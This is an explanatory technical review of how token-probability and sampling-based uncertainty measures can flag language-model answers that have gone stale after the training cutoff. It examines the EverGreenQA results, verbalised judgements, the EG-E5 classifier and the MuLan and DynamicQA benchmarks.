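# Detecting when a language model's factual answer may be stale: uncertainty metrics as signals of time-sensitive knowledge

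## Stale answers, changing facts and measures of uncertainty

A large language model learns from text that ends at some date, its training cutoff. When it answers without looking anything up, it can therefore repeat something that was true a few years ago and no longer is, such as who governs a country or owns a company. The model's own uncertainty may be a warning sign. Researchers can measure it from the probability the model computes for each word it produces, or from how much its answers agree when it answers the same question several times. They use these measures to predict which answers are wrong, and since 2023 several groups have tested whether the same measures can also flag questions whose answers change over time.

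### What a detector could aim at

In late May and early June 2025, public broadcasters from 18 countries asked four AI assistants questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems. In one example, ChatGPT referred to Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, although Friedrich Merz had taken office a month earlier, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default, and OpenAI's release notes list that model's training cutoff as June 2024, almost a year before the change of chancellor. The cutoff may not fully explain the error, since the assistants could also draw on web sources. The EBU attributes some factual errors to assistants misrepresenting up-to-date sources, and others to outdated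 sources.

Someone who wants to catch stale answers automatically can try to detect any of four things. One is whether the question is mutable, meaning that its correct answer changes over time, as with "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" A question whose answer stays the same, such as "Who was the first chancellor of the Federal Republic?", is called evergreen. Mutability is a property of the question, so it is the same for every model.

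A drifted fact is one whose correct answer has changed since a given model's training cutoff. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give a formal version. They treat a fact $\phi$ as an entity paired with a relation (Germany, head of government) and write $a^*(\phi, t)$ for the correct answer at time $t$. For a model with cutoff $\tau$, the fact has drifted if

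$$a^*(\phi, \tau) \neq a^*(\phi, t_{\text{now}}).$$

The definition compares the state of the world at two dates, not what the model learned. Oddly, a fact that changed and then changed back between those dates therefore counts as undrifted.

A stale answer is a model output that was once correct but no longer is. A wrong answer is any answer that is incorrect when the question is asked, whatever the reason.

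The four can easily differ. Merz was still chancellor on 29 November 2026, when Karnitschnig (2026) wrote about his foreign policy in *Germany's accidental chancellor*. The table covers the chancellor question as of that date for a model with GPT-4o's cutoff and an imagined model with a January 2026 cutoff.

| Training cutoff | Question | Answer | Mutable question? | Drifted fact? | Stale answer? | Wrong answer? |
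|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Who is the chancellor? | Scholz | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| June 2024 | Who is the chancellor? | Merz | yes | yes | no | no |
| June 2024 | Who is the chancellor? | someone who never held the office | yes | yes | no | yes |
| January 2026 | Who is the chancellor? | Merz | yes | no | no | no |
| January 2026 | Who is the chancellor? | Scholz | yes | no | yes | yes |
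| either | Who was the first chancellor? | Ludwig Erhard (in fact Konrad Adenauer) | no | no | no | yes |

By definition, a drifted fact belongs to a mutable question, and a stale answer is both wrong and an answer to a mutable question. The reverse is not necessarily true in any of these cases.

In the fifth row, a model trained in 2026 gives a stale answer even though it had every chance to learn about Merz. Elbadry and colleagues found a real example of this when they asked Llama-2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020. The model named Toshiba, a former owner, instead of Sharp. Ownership had changed before the cutoff, so the fact had not drifted, but the answer was still stale. The third row is a confabulation, an answer that was never correct and that the model produced without support in its training data. Llama-2 also did this when it named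 Bilić as the 2026 coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva. Bilić is not in the researchers' list of the club's coaches.

A detector's usefulness depends on what it is built to detect. If it flagged every mutable question, the up-to-date model in the fourth row would have to check an answer that was right, while a detector of wrong answers would also flag the Erhard mistake, which has nothing to do with time. Researchers developed the uncertainty measures below for wrong answers, and predicting whether a model's answer is correct is called self-knowledge estimation. Whether the measures also work for the other three targets has to be tested.

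### Reading uncertainty from token probabilities

A language model produces its answer piece by piece. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. The six models that Elbadry and colleagues tested have vocabularies of between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Given the question and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model computes a number $z_w$, called a logit, for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

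$$p_t(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(z_v)}$$

The software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. Below, $q$ is the question, $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $x_t$ given the question and the tokens before it.

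The first-token probability, $p(x_1 \mid q)$, takes the least compute of the uncertainty measures, since it needs only one run of the model. A low value means high uncertainty. It works adequately if the answer starts with the name in question. If the answer starts with "The chancellor is", the first token is "The", and its probability doesn't reflect how uncertain the model is about who governs Germany. For this reason, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) prefer measures of the whole answer in *DYNAMICQA*, citing earlier work that found the first token to be a poor stand-in for the full sequence.

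Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at a position, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w \in V} p_t(w) \log p_t(w)$$

It is zero if one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, if all tokens are equally probable, which comes to about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). An answer has as many entropies as it has tokens, so one needs a rule for combining them. Mean token entropy is their average and maximum token entropy the largest of them:

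$$H_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_{\text{max}} = \max_{t} H_t$$

The maximum token uncertainty is attractive for factual questions because perhaps only one token in a sentence of a dozen, the start of a surname, is really uncertain, and averaging over the sentence dilutes that uncertainty.

A different family of measures uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and its logarithm is the sequence log-probability:

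$$\log p(x \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Every further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers look less certain than short ones even if the model hesitates over neither. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) gives this as the reason why researchers normalise by length. Perplexity does so, and Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, use it alongside mean token entropy in their tests on the EverGreenQA dataset:

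$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p(x \mid q)}{T}\right) = p(x \mid q)^{-1/T}$$

If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.684 and the sequence log-probability is −0.380. Dividing by three, changing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of about 1.135. A perplexity of $k$ corresponds to a uniform choice among $k$ tokens at each step, so 1.135 is close to certainty. A twelve-token answer that repeats the same three probabilities four times has a lower log-probability, −1.52, but the same perplexity.

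For the same answer, entropy can also change while perplexity does not. Suppose that at the second position, one rival token has all of the remaining probability of 0.2. The entropy there is 0.50. If that probability is instead split evenly among ten tokens, at 0.02 each, the entropy nearly doubles to 0.96, but the perplexity stays the same because the chosen token still has probability 0.8.

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", starts from the observation that tokens differ in how much they matter to the meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), by Duan and colleagues, introduced the method, and *CoT-UQ* (2025) writes out the token-level version:

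$$\text{SAR}_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \tilde{R}(x_t)$$

Here $\tilde{R}(x_t)$ is the relevance of the token, scaled so that the relevances in an answer add up to one. (Both papers call $-\log p$ "token entropy", although it depends only on the chosen token and is not the entropy $H_t$ defined above.) With equal weights, the formula gives 0.127 for the three-token answer, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. If deleting the second token would change the meaning most, and that token has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the score rises to 0.194. If the third token has the weight of 0.8 instead, the score falls to 0.074. Full SAR adds a second stage, similar to semantic entropy, that compares several sampled answers.

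Elbadry and colleagues also test two simpler signals: the margin between the most probable tokens at a position and the length of the answer.

All the token-level measures mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, and SAR only reduces the problem. If a model assigns a 50% probability to starting its answer with "Merz" and 50% to starting with "Friedrich", the entropy of the first token is 0.69, although both openings refer to the same man.

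### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy is the best-known remedy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), the paper in which Kuhn and colleagues proposed it, sets out three steps. One begins by sampling $M$ answers to the same question, drawing tokens at random so that the answers can differ. One then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. The test for sameness is entailment in both directions: a second, smaller language model judges whether answer A implies answer B and whether B implies A, and only if both hold do they go into one group. Finally one adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $g$ and takes the entropy over groups instead of over tokens:

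$$p(g \mid q) = \sum_{s \in g} p(s \mid q), \qquad SE(q) = -\sum_{g} p(g \mid q) \log p(g \mid q)$$

For example, a model might answer the chancellor question ten times, naming Scholz six times in various wordings, Merz three times and Angela Merkel once. If each group's probability is its share of the samples, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten answers name Scholz in different phrasings, the entropy is zero, whether or not Scholz is the correct answer.

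The estimate depends on the formula. Marjanović and colleagues take the plain average of $-\log p(g \mid q)$ over the groups observed, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. On the ten answers above, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. Semantic entropy values are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within a study. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. Researchers often raise the temperature, a number by which they divide the logits before the softmax. Values above one flatten the distribution, so less probable answers appear more often. Marjanović and colleagues rely on this to elicit the different answers that a model has stored.

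Two other measures also work from repeated samples. Lexical similarity is the average similarity in wording over all pairs of sampled answers:

$$LS(q) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(s_i, s_j)$$

A high value means that the samples agree. The similarity function is typically ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It needs no second model to judge meaning, but it can misjudge whether two answers agree. "Olaf Scholz is chancellor of Germany" and "Friedrich Merz is chancellor of Germany" contradict each other, yet they score 0.67 because they share four of their six words. The score is only 0.29 for "Merz" and "Friedrich Merz is chancellor of Germany", which agree.

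The graph-Laplacian score treats each sampled answer as a node in a network and weights the link between two answers by their similarity. The Laplacian is a matrix computed from these weights, and the number of its eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate clusters in the network. A score based on the eigenvalues therefore gives a graded count of distinct answers, so the researcher does not have to decide yes or no whether two answers mean the same thing.

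### Missing knowledge and competing answers

A high score on any of these measures does not show why the model is uncertain. Marjanović and colleagues describe two reasons. The training text may have contained very little about the fact, as with the birthplace of an obscure poet, so the model assigns no answer a high probability. Or the text may have contained several incompatible answers, each often enough to affect the model's predictions. They call this second state intra-memory conflict and expect it for disputed facts and facts that change.

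When a fact changes over time, a model's training text contains more than one answer. News text gathered up to June 2024, for example, covers about sixteen years with Merkel as German chancellor and two and a half with Scholz. A language model is trained to predict each next word from the words before it, and in this text "the German chancellor" is sometimes followed by one name and sometimes by the other, so both should end up with substantial probability. If the fact had never changed, most of the probability would fall on one answer. Marjanović and colleagues therefore predict that the model's output should have higher entropy for changing facts, and that it should take more effort to shift the model to a new answer.

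Even before any experiment, there are two reasons to doubt that uncertainty signals a stale answer. Training text usually makes clear which period it is about, so a model may learn to connect each name with its years, and the names then stop competing once a question mentions a date. The more serious problem is that text from before June 2024 cannot include Merz becoming chancellor in May 2025, so the split between Merkel and Scholz would be the same if Scholz were still in office. Competing answers reflect changes before the cutoff, which makes them possible evidence that a question is mutable. They are evidence that a fact has drifted only to the extent that facts that changed often in the past keep changing.

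The two sources of uncertainty can also produce the same entropy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one eighth to each of the eight coaches a football club has had, and the same probability to each of eight villages where an obscure poet might have been born. The entropy over answers is 2.08 nats in both cases, even though the club's coach changes over time and the poet's birthplace does not.

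Statisticians draw a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that more data would reduce. Marjanović and colleagues liken intra-memory conflict to aleatoric uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) splits the total uncertainty about an answer's meaning into the same two parts, and the aleatoric part is semantic entropy. Estimating the epistemic part would require averaging over the many different models that the training data could have produced, which is barely feasible for models with billions of parameters.

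Semantic entropy can be high because a model lacks information, as well as because it has learned competing answers. In that decomposition, "aleatoric" refers to the spread of answers under one given model, and a model that learned almost nothing about the poet can also have a wide spread. Marjanović and colleagues say that both missing and competing information can flatten the output distribution.

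### Yardsticks

To test a measure, researchers compare its scores with a yes-or-no label that marks each case as mutable or evergreen, drifted or not, or right or wrong. They report the match in several ways, and the choice can make the same weak signal look better or worse.

The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a straight-line fit on the other, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%. A correlation can be statistically significant and still be too weak to be useful. With 400 cases, a correlation of about 0.1 is significant at the usual 5% level, but it explains only about 1% of the variation.

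AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1. Suppose two stale answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The stale answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a stale and a sound answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.67 if the positive and negative cases are equally numerous and their scores follow bell curves of the same width.

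The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The chance level of the AUPRC is the share of positives in the data, so the score can be misleading on its own. An AUPRC of 0.5 is a strong result if one case in ten is positive, but no better than chance if half are. In the example with five answers, the AUPRC is 0.83, the same as the AUROC, but its chance level is 0.4.

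Some experiments also use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which suits methods that give a yes or no, such as asking a model whether a question's answer changes. Pletenev and colleagues also report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves in a simulation that refuses the most uncertain ones.

McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$ belongs to logistic regression, a standard method that turns one or more scores into a predicted probability for a yes-or-no label. It compares the log-likelihood of the fitted model, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the true labels, with that of an empty model that predicts the overall share of positives every time:

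$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{fitted}}}{\log L_{\text{empty}}}$$

A pseudo-$R^2$ of zero means that the score adds nothing. Values tend to be lower than for the ordinary $R^2$, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 is a very good fit. Small values still mean little improvement. On a balanced set, for example, the empty model gives every true label a probability of 0.5, and a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.07 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) has risen only to 0.525.

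## Perplexity and token entropy on changing questions: the EverGreenQA test

A model that has learned several competing answers to a changing question should be less certain about it than about a question whose answer never changes. Pletenev and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025 by measuring the perplexity and mean token entropy of eleven models on 400 questions, half of them mutable, and comparing the scores with labels that linguists had assigned. They found a weak link between the scores and the labels in every model.

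### The questions and their labels

The EverGreenQA dataset contains 4,757 factual questions with answers, each labeled evergreen or mutable. Most of the questions come from people trying out an AI chat assistant. Trained linguists assigned the labels and wrote the answers from scratch. Because most of the collected questions were mutable, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 1,449 more, which the linguists checked. The paper's main text describes these additions as evergreen only, but an appendix gives a prompt for generating both kinds. GPT-4.1 also translated the questions from Russian into English, and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese. The researchers set aside 1,270 questions for testing and used the other 3,487 for training.

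The linguists mostly treated a fact as established if it had stood for 20 to 30 years. The version of the paper published at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, adds four criteria for an evergreen question: it concerns something extremely unlikely to change over decades, contains no time words such as "current" or "next", avoids roles and superlatives that involve living people, and does not ask about trends or popularity.

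Some cases remain hard even with these rules. The linguists labelled the area of Liechtenstein evergreen but the length of the Amazon mutable. "Name the largest lakes on our planet" is evergreen, because nobody expects to discover a new one, while "Which country has the longest railway?" is mutable. The year of the last solar eclipse is mutable, but the year Vesuvius last erupted is evergreen. The rule of thumb covers that eruption because it happened in 1944, although the next one will change the answer. "How many species of elephants currently live on the planet?" counts as evergreen despite the word "currently".

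The mutable label also covers two different situations. Some answers change because the world does, as when a country gets a new president. Other questions depend on the current date, such as "How old is Mike Tyson?" or "When is the next Olympics?" A model can have Tyson's date of birth stored and still be uncertain about his age because it lacks today's date. That uncertainty is about time, but it doesn't come from the conflict between stored answers that motivated the prediction.

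### What the correlations amount to

For the uncertainty test, Pletenev and colleagues drew 200 evergreen and 200 mutable questions from the dataset's test split. They computed both measures over each model's answer and correlated them with the question's label. The table gives these correlations, the pseudo-$R^2$ values from a second analysis, and the models' scores when asked directly whether a question's answer changes.

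| Model | Correlation, perplexity | Correlation, entropy | Pseudo-$R^2$, perplexity | Pseudo-$R^2$, entropy | Weighted F1 when asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.070 | 0.013 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.71 |
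| Mistral Small 24B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3 medium 4k | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 medium 128k | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.137 | 0.073 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.79 |

The suffix on most names gives the model's size, so 8B means eight billion parameters. The 4k and 128k in the Phi-3 names refer to how much text the model can process at once.

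The positive signs almost certainly reflect how the data were coded or reported. The paper describes the figures as correlations between uncertainty and "evergreen-ness", which taken literally would mean that models are less certain about facts that never change. But the same label also correlates positively with GPT-4o's use of web search, which makes sense if questions with changing answers have the higher value, or if the researchers dropped the signs.

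The correlations run from 0.17 to 0.35. To see what they are worth for detection, one can convert them to AUROC in two steps, assuming that the scores in both classes follow bell curves of the same width. The first step finds the distance $d$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations within a class. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a paper on effect sizes, gives the relation for groups of equal size:

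$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a distance of 0.345, and 0.35 to a distance of 0.747. The second step takes one mutable and one evergreen question at random. The difference between their scores follows a bell curve with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and the AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

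$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since $\Phi(0.244) = 0.60$ and $\Phi(0.528) = 0.70$, the weakest measure ranks a mutable question above an evergreen one six times in ten, and the strongest does so seven times in ten.

A detector also needs a threshold. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the strongest measure would classify about 65% of each class correctly and the weakest about 57%. Pletenev and colleagues report that mutable questions make up an average of 10% of the questions in six popular question-answering datasets. At that share, only about 17% of the questions flagged by the strongest measure would be mutable. The flags would be correct much more often for the assistant's own users, who asked mostly mutable questions.

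The correlation also depends on the proportion of mutable questions, and for a given separation between the two groups it is highest when they are equal in size. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* includes a version of the conversion for groups of unequal size. A separation that gives a correlation of 0.35 with an even split would give only about 0.22 if one question in ten were mutable, although the AUROC would stay at 0.70.

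Competing answers also may not cause the link, since mutable questions may simply be harder. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort 200 questions of each kind into simple and complex. It called 71.5% of the evergreen questions simple and 65.5% of the mutable ones, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. But a question counted as simple if it contained all the relevant information. Asking which club an obscure footballer plays for is simple in that sense, though most models won't know the answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 40% of evergreen questions correctly and 34% of mutable ones. Since uncertainty measures are meant to pick out wrong answers, they could correlate with mutability just because models get mutable questions wrong more often. Comparing only correct answers, or only wrong ones, would help separate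 the two explanations, but the 400-question test did neither.

### Does size matter?

The main text reports a weak trend toward stronger correlations in larger models, and suggests that these models may rely more on temporal cues. The figures barely support the trend. The six models with up to 14 billion parameters have an average correlation of 0.27 for perplexity and 0.28 for entropy, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for the five larger models.

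The relation between model size and correlation differs between families. The correlations rise slightly from the smaller Gemma to the larger one, but fall from 0.33 to about 0.20 between LLaMA 3.1 8B and 70B. Among the Qwen models, the middle size has the strongest correlation. With 400 questions, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09, so most of these differences could be noise. The paper's appendix reports no clear relation between size and predictive power.

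Perplexity and entropy perform about equally well. Entropy has the higher correlation in seven models and perplexity in two, but the averages differ by only 0.01.

### A conflict between the two analyses

In the appendix, Pletenev and colleagues fit logistic regressions that predict whether a question is evergreen from one uncertainty measure at a time. Most of the pseudo-$R^2$ values are below 0.07. The highest is 0.137, for the perplexity of Phi-3 128k. The researchers suggest that training on longer texts may have helped, but a single model is weak evidence for that explanation.

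The bigger problem is that these pseudo-$R^2$ values don't fit the correlations. Mistral 7B has some of the strongest correlations in the study but some of the lowest pseudo-$R^2$ values. This matters because, on a balanced set, the correlation sets a minimum for the pseudo-$R^2$.

To see why, let $s$ be +1 for a mutable question and −1 for an evergreen one, and let $x$ be the uncertainty score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A logistic regression can set the log-odds of "mutable" to $\beta x$. Its average loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per question, is then the average of $\log(1+e^{-s\beta x})$. The curvature of this function is never greater than one quarter, so for any $u$

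$$\log(1+e^{-u}) \le \ln 2 - \frac{u}{2} + \frac{u^2}{8}.$$

Now put $u = s\beta x$ and average over all questions. The average of $sx$ is the correlation $r$, and the average of $x^2$ is 1, so the loss is at most $\ln 2 - \beta r/2 + \beta^2/8$. Choosing $\beta = 2r$ makes this $\ln 2 - r^2/2$. The best-fitting regression does at least as well, and the empty model has a loss of exactly $\ln 2$ on a balanced set. Therefore

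$$R^2_{\text{McF}} \ge \frac{r^2}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.72\, r^2.$$

For weak correlations and bell-shaped scores, the pseudo-$R^2$ should also be close to this minimum. Mistral 7B's perplexity has a correlation of 0.33, which implies a pseudo-$R^2$ of at least 0.079, but the appendix reports 0.016. For its entropy, the minimum is 0.088 and the reported value is 0.012. Even allowing for rounding, 17 of the 22 reported values are below the minimum implied by their correlations.

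So the two analyses cannot both be ordinary calculations on the same 400 questions. The correlations may not be Pearson correlations, as the argument above assumes. Pletenev and colleagues did not name the coefficient in their first version, released in May 2025. The EMNLP version calls it Pearson's, but the figures are identical. If they were rank correlations, a few answers with extreme perplexity could explain some of the mismatch. Other possible explanations are a different or unbalanced set of questions, a penalty in the regression that shrinks its coefficients, or an evaluation on questions that the regression had not seen. The regressions may also have had a different target, because the caption refers to predicting "evergreen probability" instead of the label. The appendix also lists the Phi-3 models as "mini", while the correlation analysis lists them as "medium". Neither version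 of the paper gives enough detail to determine the cause of the mismatch.

The signal is still weak whether the correlation coefficients or the pseudo-$R^2$ values are correct. If the coefficients are Spearman rank correlations, the AUROC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + r/\sqrt{3}$, a formula that doesn't assume normal distributions, and the range is again 0.60 to 0.70. If the pseudo-$R^2$ values are correct, they correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.57 to 0.67 for every model except Phi-3 128k, whose perplexity would reach about 0.74. The models can't be ranked, though, because the ones that look best in one analysis can look worst in the other.

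### Asking the model outright

Pletenev and colleagues also asked the eleven models and GPT-4.1 for a verbalised judgement, a direct reply on whether a question's answer changes. Their prompt defined mutable questions as those whose answer typically changes "over the course of several years or less" and gave five examples of each kind. The linguists used a longer period of 20 to 30 years, so a model could follow the prompt correctly and still disagree with a label.

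They scored the replies by weighted F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. Averaged over the seven languages, LLaMA 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and Qwen 2.5 32B 0.874, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 0.807. Phi-3 128k scored lowest, at 0.366. No language was consistently much harder than the others.

The random baseline is 0.637, compared with 0.5 for a balanced set, which suggests that about three quarters of the test questions belong to one class. The two Phi-3 models scored below this baseline, and LLaMA 3.1 8B scored only slightly above it, at 0.674.

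The researchers conclude that uncertainty is a noticeably weaker signal than verbalised judgements. This is clearly right for the better models. A judge that classified 88% of each class correctly would have a correlation of 0.76 with the labels on a balanced set, more than twice the best correlation for uncertainty. The conclusion is doubtful for the weakest models. If three quarters of the questions belong to one class and LLaMA 3.1 8B's perplexity has the AUROC of 0.69 implied by its correlation, a well-placed threshold would reach a weighted F1 of about 0.72, higher than the score for the model's verbalised judgements. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that a small model's uncertainty may contain some information about changeability that the model does not express when asked.

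Newer models are better at the verbal task. In *DeepPavlov Strikes Back*, Nikolaev, Ionov and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same test questions, with ten examples in the prompt. Its weighted F1 averaged 0.933 and was above 0.92 in all seven languages. This was a single run, and the two papers share an author, so it is not a fully independent check. Still, the average is higher than every result from 2025, and gpt-oss-120b is well behind the best models of late 2026.

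Nikolaev and colleagues did not measure perplexity or entropy, and nobody seems to have repeated that part of the experiment on 2026 models. The uncertainty results therefore describe models from 2024 and early 2025. We don't know whether the link has since become stronger or weaker.

Models do less well at estimating how often an answer changes. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) gave six models 4,031 questions and twelve options, from "within an hour" to "never". Gemma 3 27B did best, matching the reference label exactly on 52% of questions, or 79% if a neighbouring option also counted. The labels are also imperfect, since they are the majority answer from 13 runs of LLaMA 3.3 70B, and human annotators agreed with them on 76% of 240 sampled questions.

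Piryani and colleagues judge that, for more than a quarter of the questions, how quickly the answer changes depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, then stay the same for years. A yes-or-no label doesn't capture this variation, and an uncertainty measure fixed at training time seems unlikely to track it.

*Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of confidence estimation, used a language model's verbalised judgements to remove time-sensitive questions from its data, because their reference answers might have gone out of date. Its examples include questions about the prime minister of Japan, the latest version of Android and the age of the president of France.

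### A classifier that reads only the question

Pletenev and colleagues also trained a classifier, EG-E5, which takes a question and returns the probability that it is evergreen. It is built on multilingual E5-large, a 560-million-parameter model that turns text into numerical representations. EG-E5 reaches an average weighted F1 of 0.906 on the test set, ranging from 0.897 to 0.913 across languages. In 2025 this was better than any of the prompted models.

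gpt-oss-120b has since passed it, but EG-E5 is far cheaper to run. Nikolaev and colleagues measured 6.3 milliseconds per question for EG-E5 and 539 for gpt-oss-120b on the same type of graphics processor. A smaller classifier based on BERT, an older language model, took 0.4 milliseconds and scored 0.87.

Part of EG-E5's lead probably comes from learning the conventions of this dataset, since the training and test questions have the same source and the same linguists labelled both. To check how well the classifier transfers, the researchers retrained it on EverGreenQA alone and tested it on FreshQA, a separate benchmark of 600 questions sorted by how fast their answers change. It clearly transferred, but its average F1 fell from 0.967 on held-out EverGreenQA questions to 0.833 on FreshQA.

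EG-E5 mistakes evergreen questions for mutable ones twice as often as the reverse, which is the safer error for a system that looks up whatever might have changed. It misclassifies superlatives in both directions, treating "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as evergreen and "What is the oldest currency?" as mutable. It also missed that the number of books by Stephen King can still grow, because the wording alone doesn't reveal whether an author is alive. Questions about recent years are also difficult for it. It labelled a question about who won an award for best actor in 2024 as mutable, although the answer is settled, and the researchers point out that the classifier has no access to the current date.

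A few of these errors reflect the labels as much as the classifier. For example, a reader who applied the researchers' criteria strictly might agree with EG-E5's classification of the question about elephant species that "currently" exist.

EG-E5 does not use the answering model's output, so it can detect that a question is mutable but not that a particular model's answer has gone stale.

### The case for a complementary role

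In the appendix, Pletenev and colleagues write that their results support using uncertainty measures as "complementary features rather than standalone predictors of evergreen-ness". The results show that no measure predicts the label well alone. However, the researchers infer that the measures would complement other features without testing it, since each regression contains a single uncertainty measure and no text classifier or verbalised judgement.

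Adding perplexity, a weak predictor, to EG-E5, a strong one, may not improve detection. If perplexity is higher mainly on questions with obvious signs of change, such as "current president" or "next Olympics", it would add nothing, because EG-E5 already recognises these questions from their wording. It would help only if it were also higher on mutable questions that look stable, or lower on evergreen questions that look changeable. The correlations do not show which is the case.

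Even with no overlap, the gain would be small on average. Imagine that EG-E5 classifies 91% of each class correctly, and that its score and the best uncertainty measure are independent within each class. With bell-shaped scores, the squared distances between the class averages add up:

$$d_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{2.68^2 + 0.75^2} \approx 2.78$$

The combined accuracy would be $\Phi(2.78/2)$, or about 92%. The benefit could be larger on questions whose wording gives no clue, such as some of the superlatives, because 65% accuracy is then better than chance.

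An easy direct test would be to predict the linguists' labels from EG-E5's probability, with and without perplexity, and compare the results on new questions. Pletenev and colleagues combine the classifier with uncertainty measures elsewhere in the paper, but they use the combination to predict whether a model's answer is correct rather than to predict these labels.

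## Two fact benchmarks that disagree: MuLan and DynamicQA

The EverGreenQA test did not show whether models are less certain about changing questions because the answers change or because the questions are harder. Two benchmarks from 2024, MuLan and DynamicQA, also compare a model's uncertainty on changing and unchanging facts. Both take their facts from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers and bots maintain. Models were clearly less confident about changing facts on MuLan, but on DynamicQA the difference was small and its direction varied. Much of this conflict comes from differences in how the benchmarks classify facts as changing.

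### MuLan's control group

A Wikidata fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Germany, capital, Berlin. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) sorts 35 relations into three groups. Twelve have a single fixed answer, like a person's place of birth. Ten have several fixed answers, like the countries that border Chile. Thirteen are mutable, like a team's head coach. The benchmark covers up to 1,500 well-known subjects per relation, for a total of about 47,000 queries. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", and each relation has five wordings.

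The several-answer group is the key control because a mutable fact also has several correct answers if past ones count. A model's training text is shuffled, and it may include one sentence in which the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon plays for Juventus and another in which he plays for Paris Saint-Germain, just as it may include one sentence about France's border with Germany and another about its border with Spain. In both cases the same opening has more than one continuation, so the model should split its probability. Lower confidence about Buffon's club than about his birthplace might therefore show only that the club question has several answers. A signal of change must also distinguish facts like Buffon's club from facts like France's neighbours.

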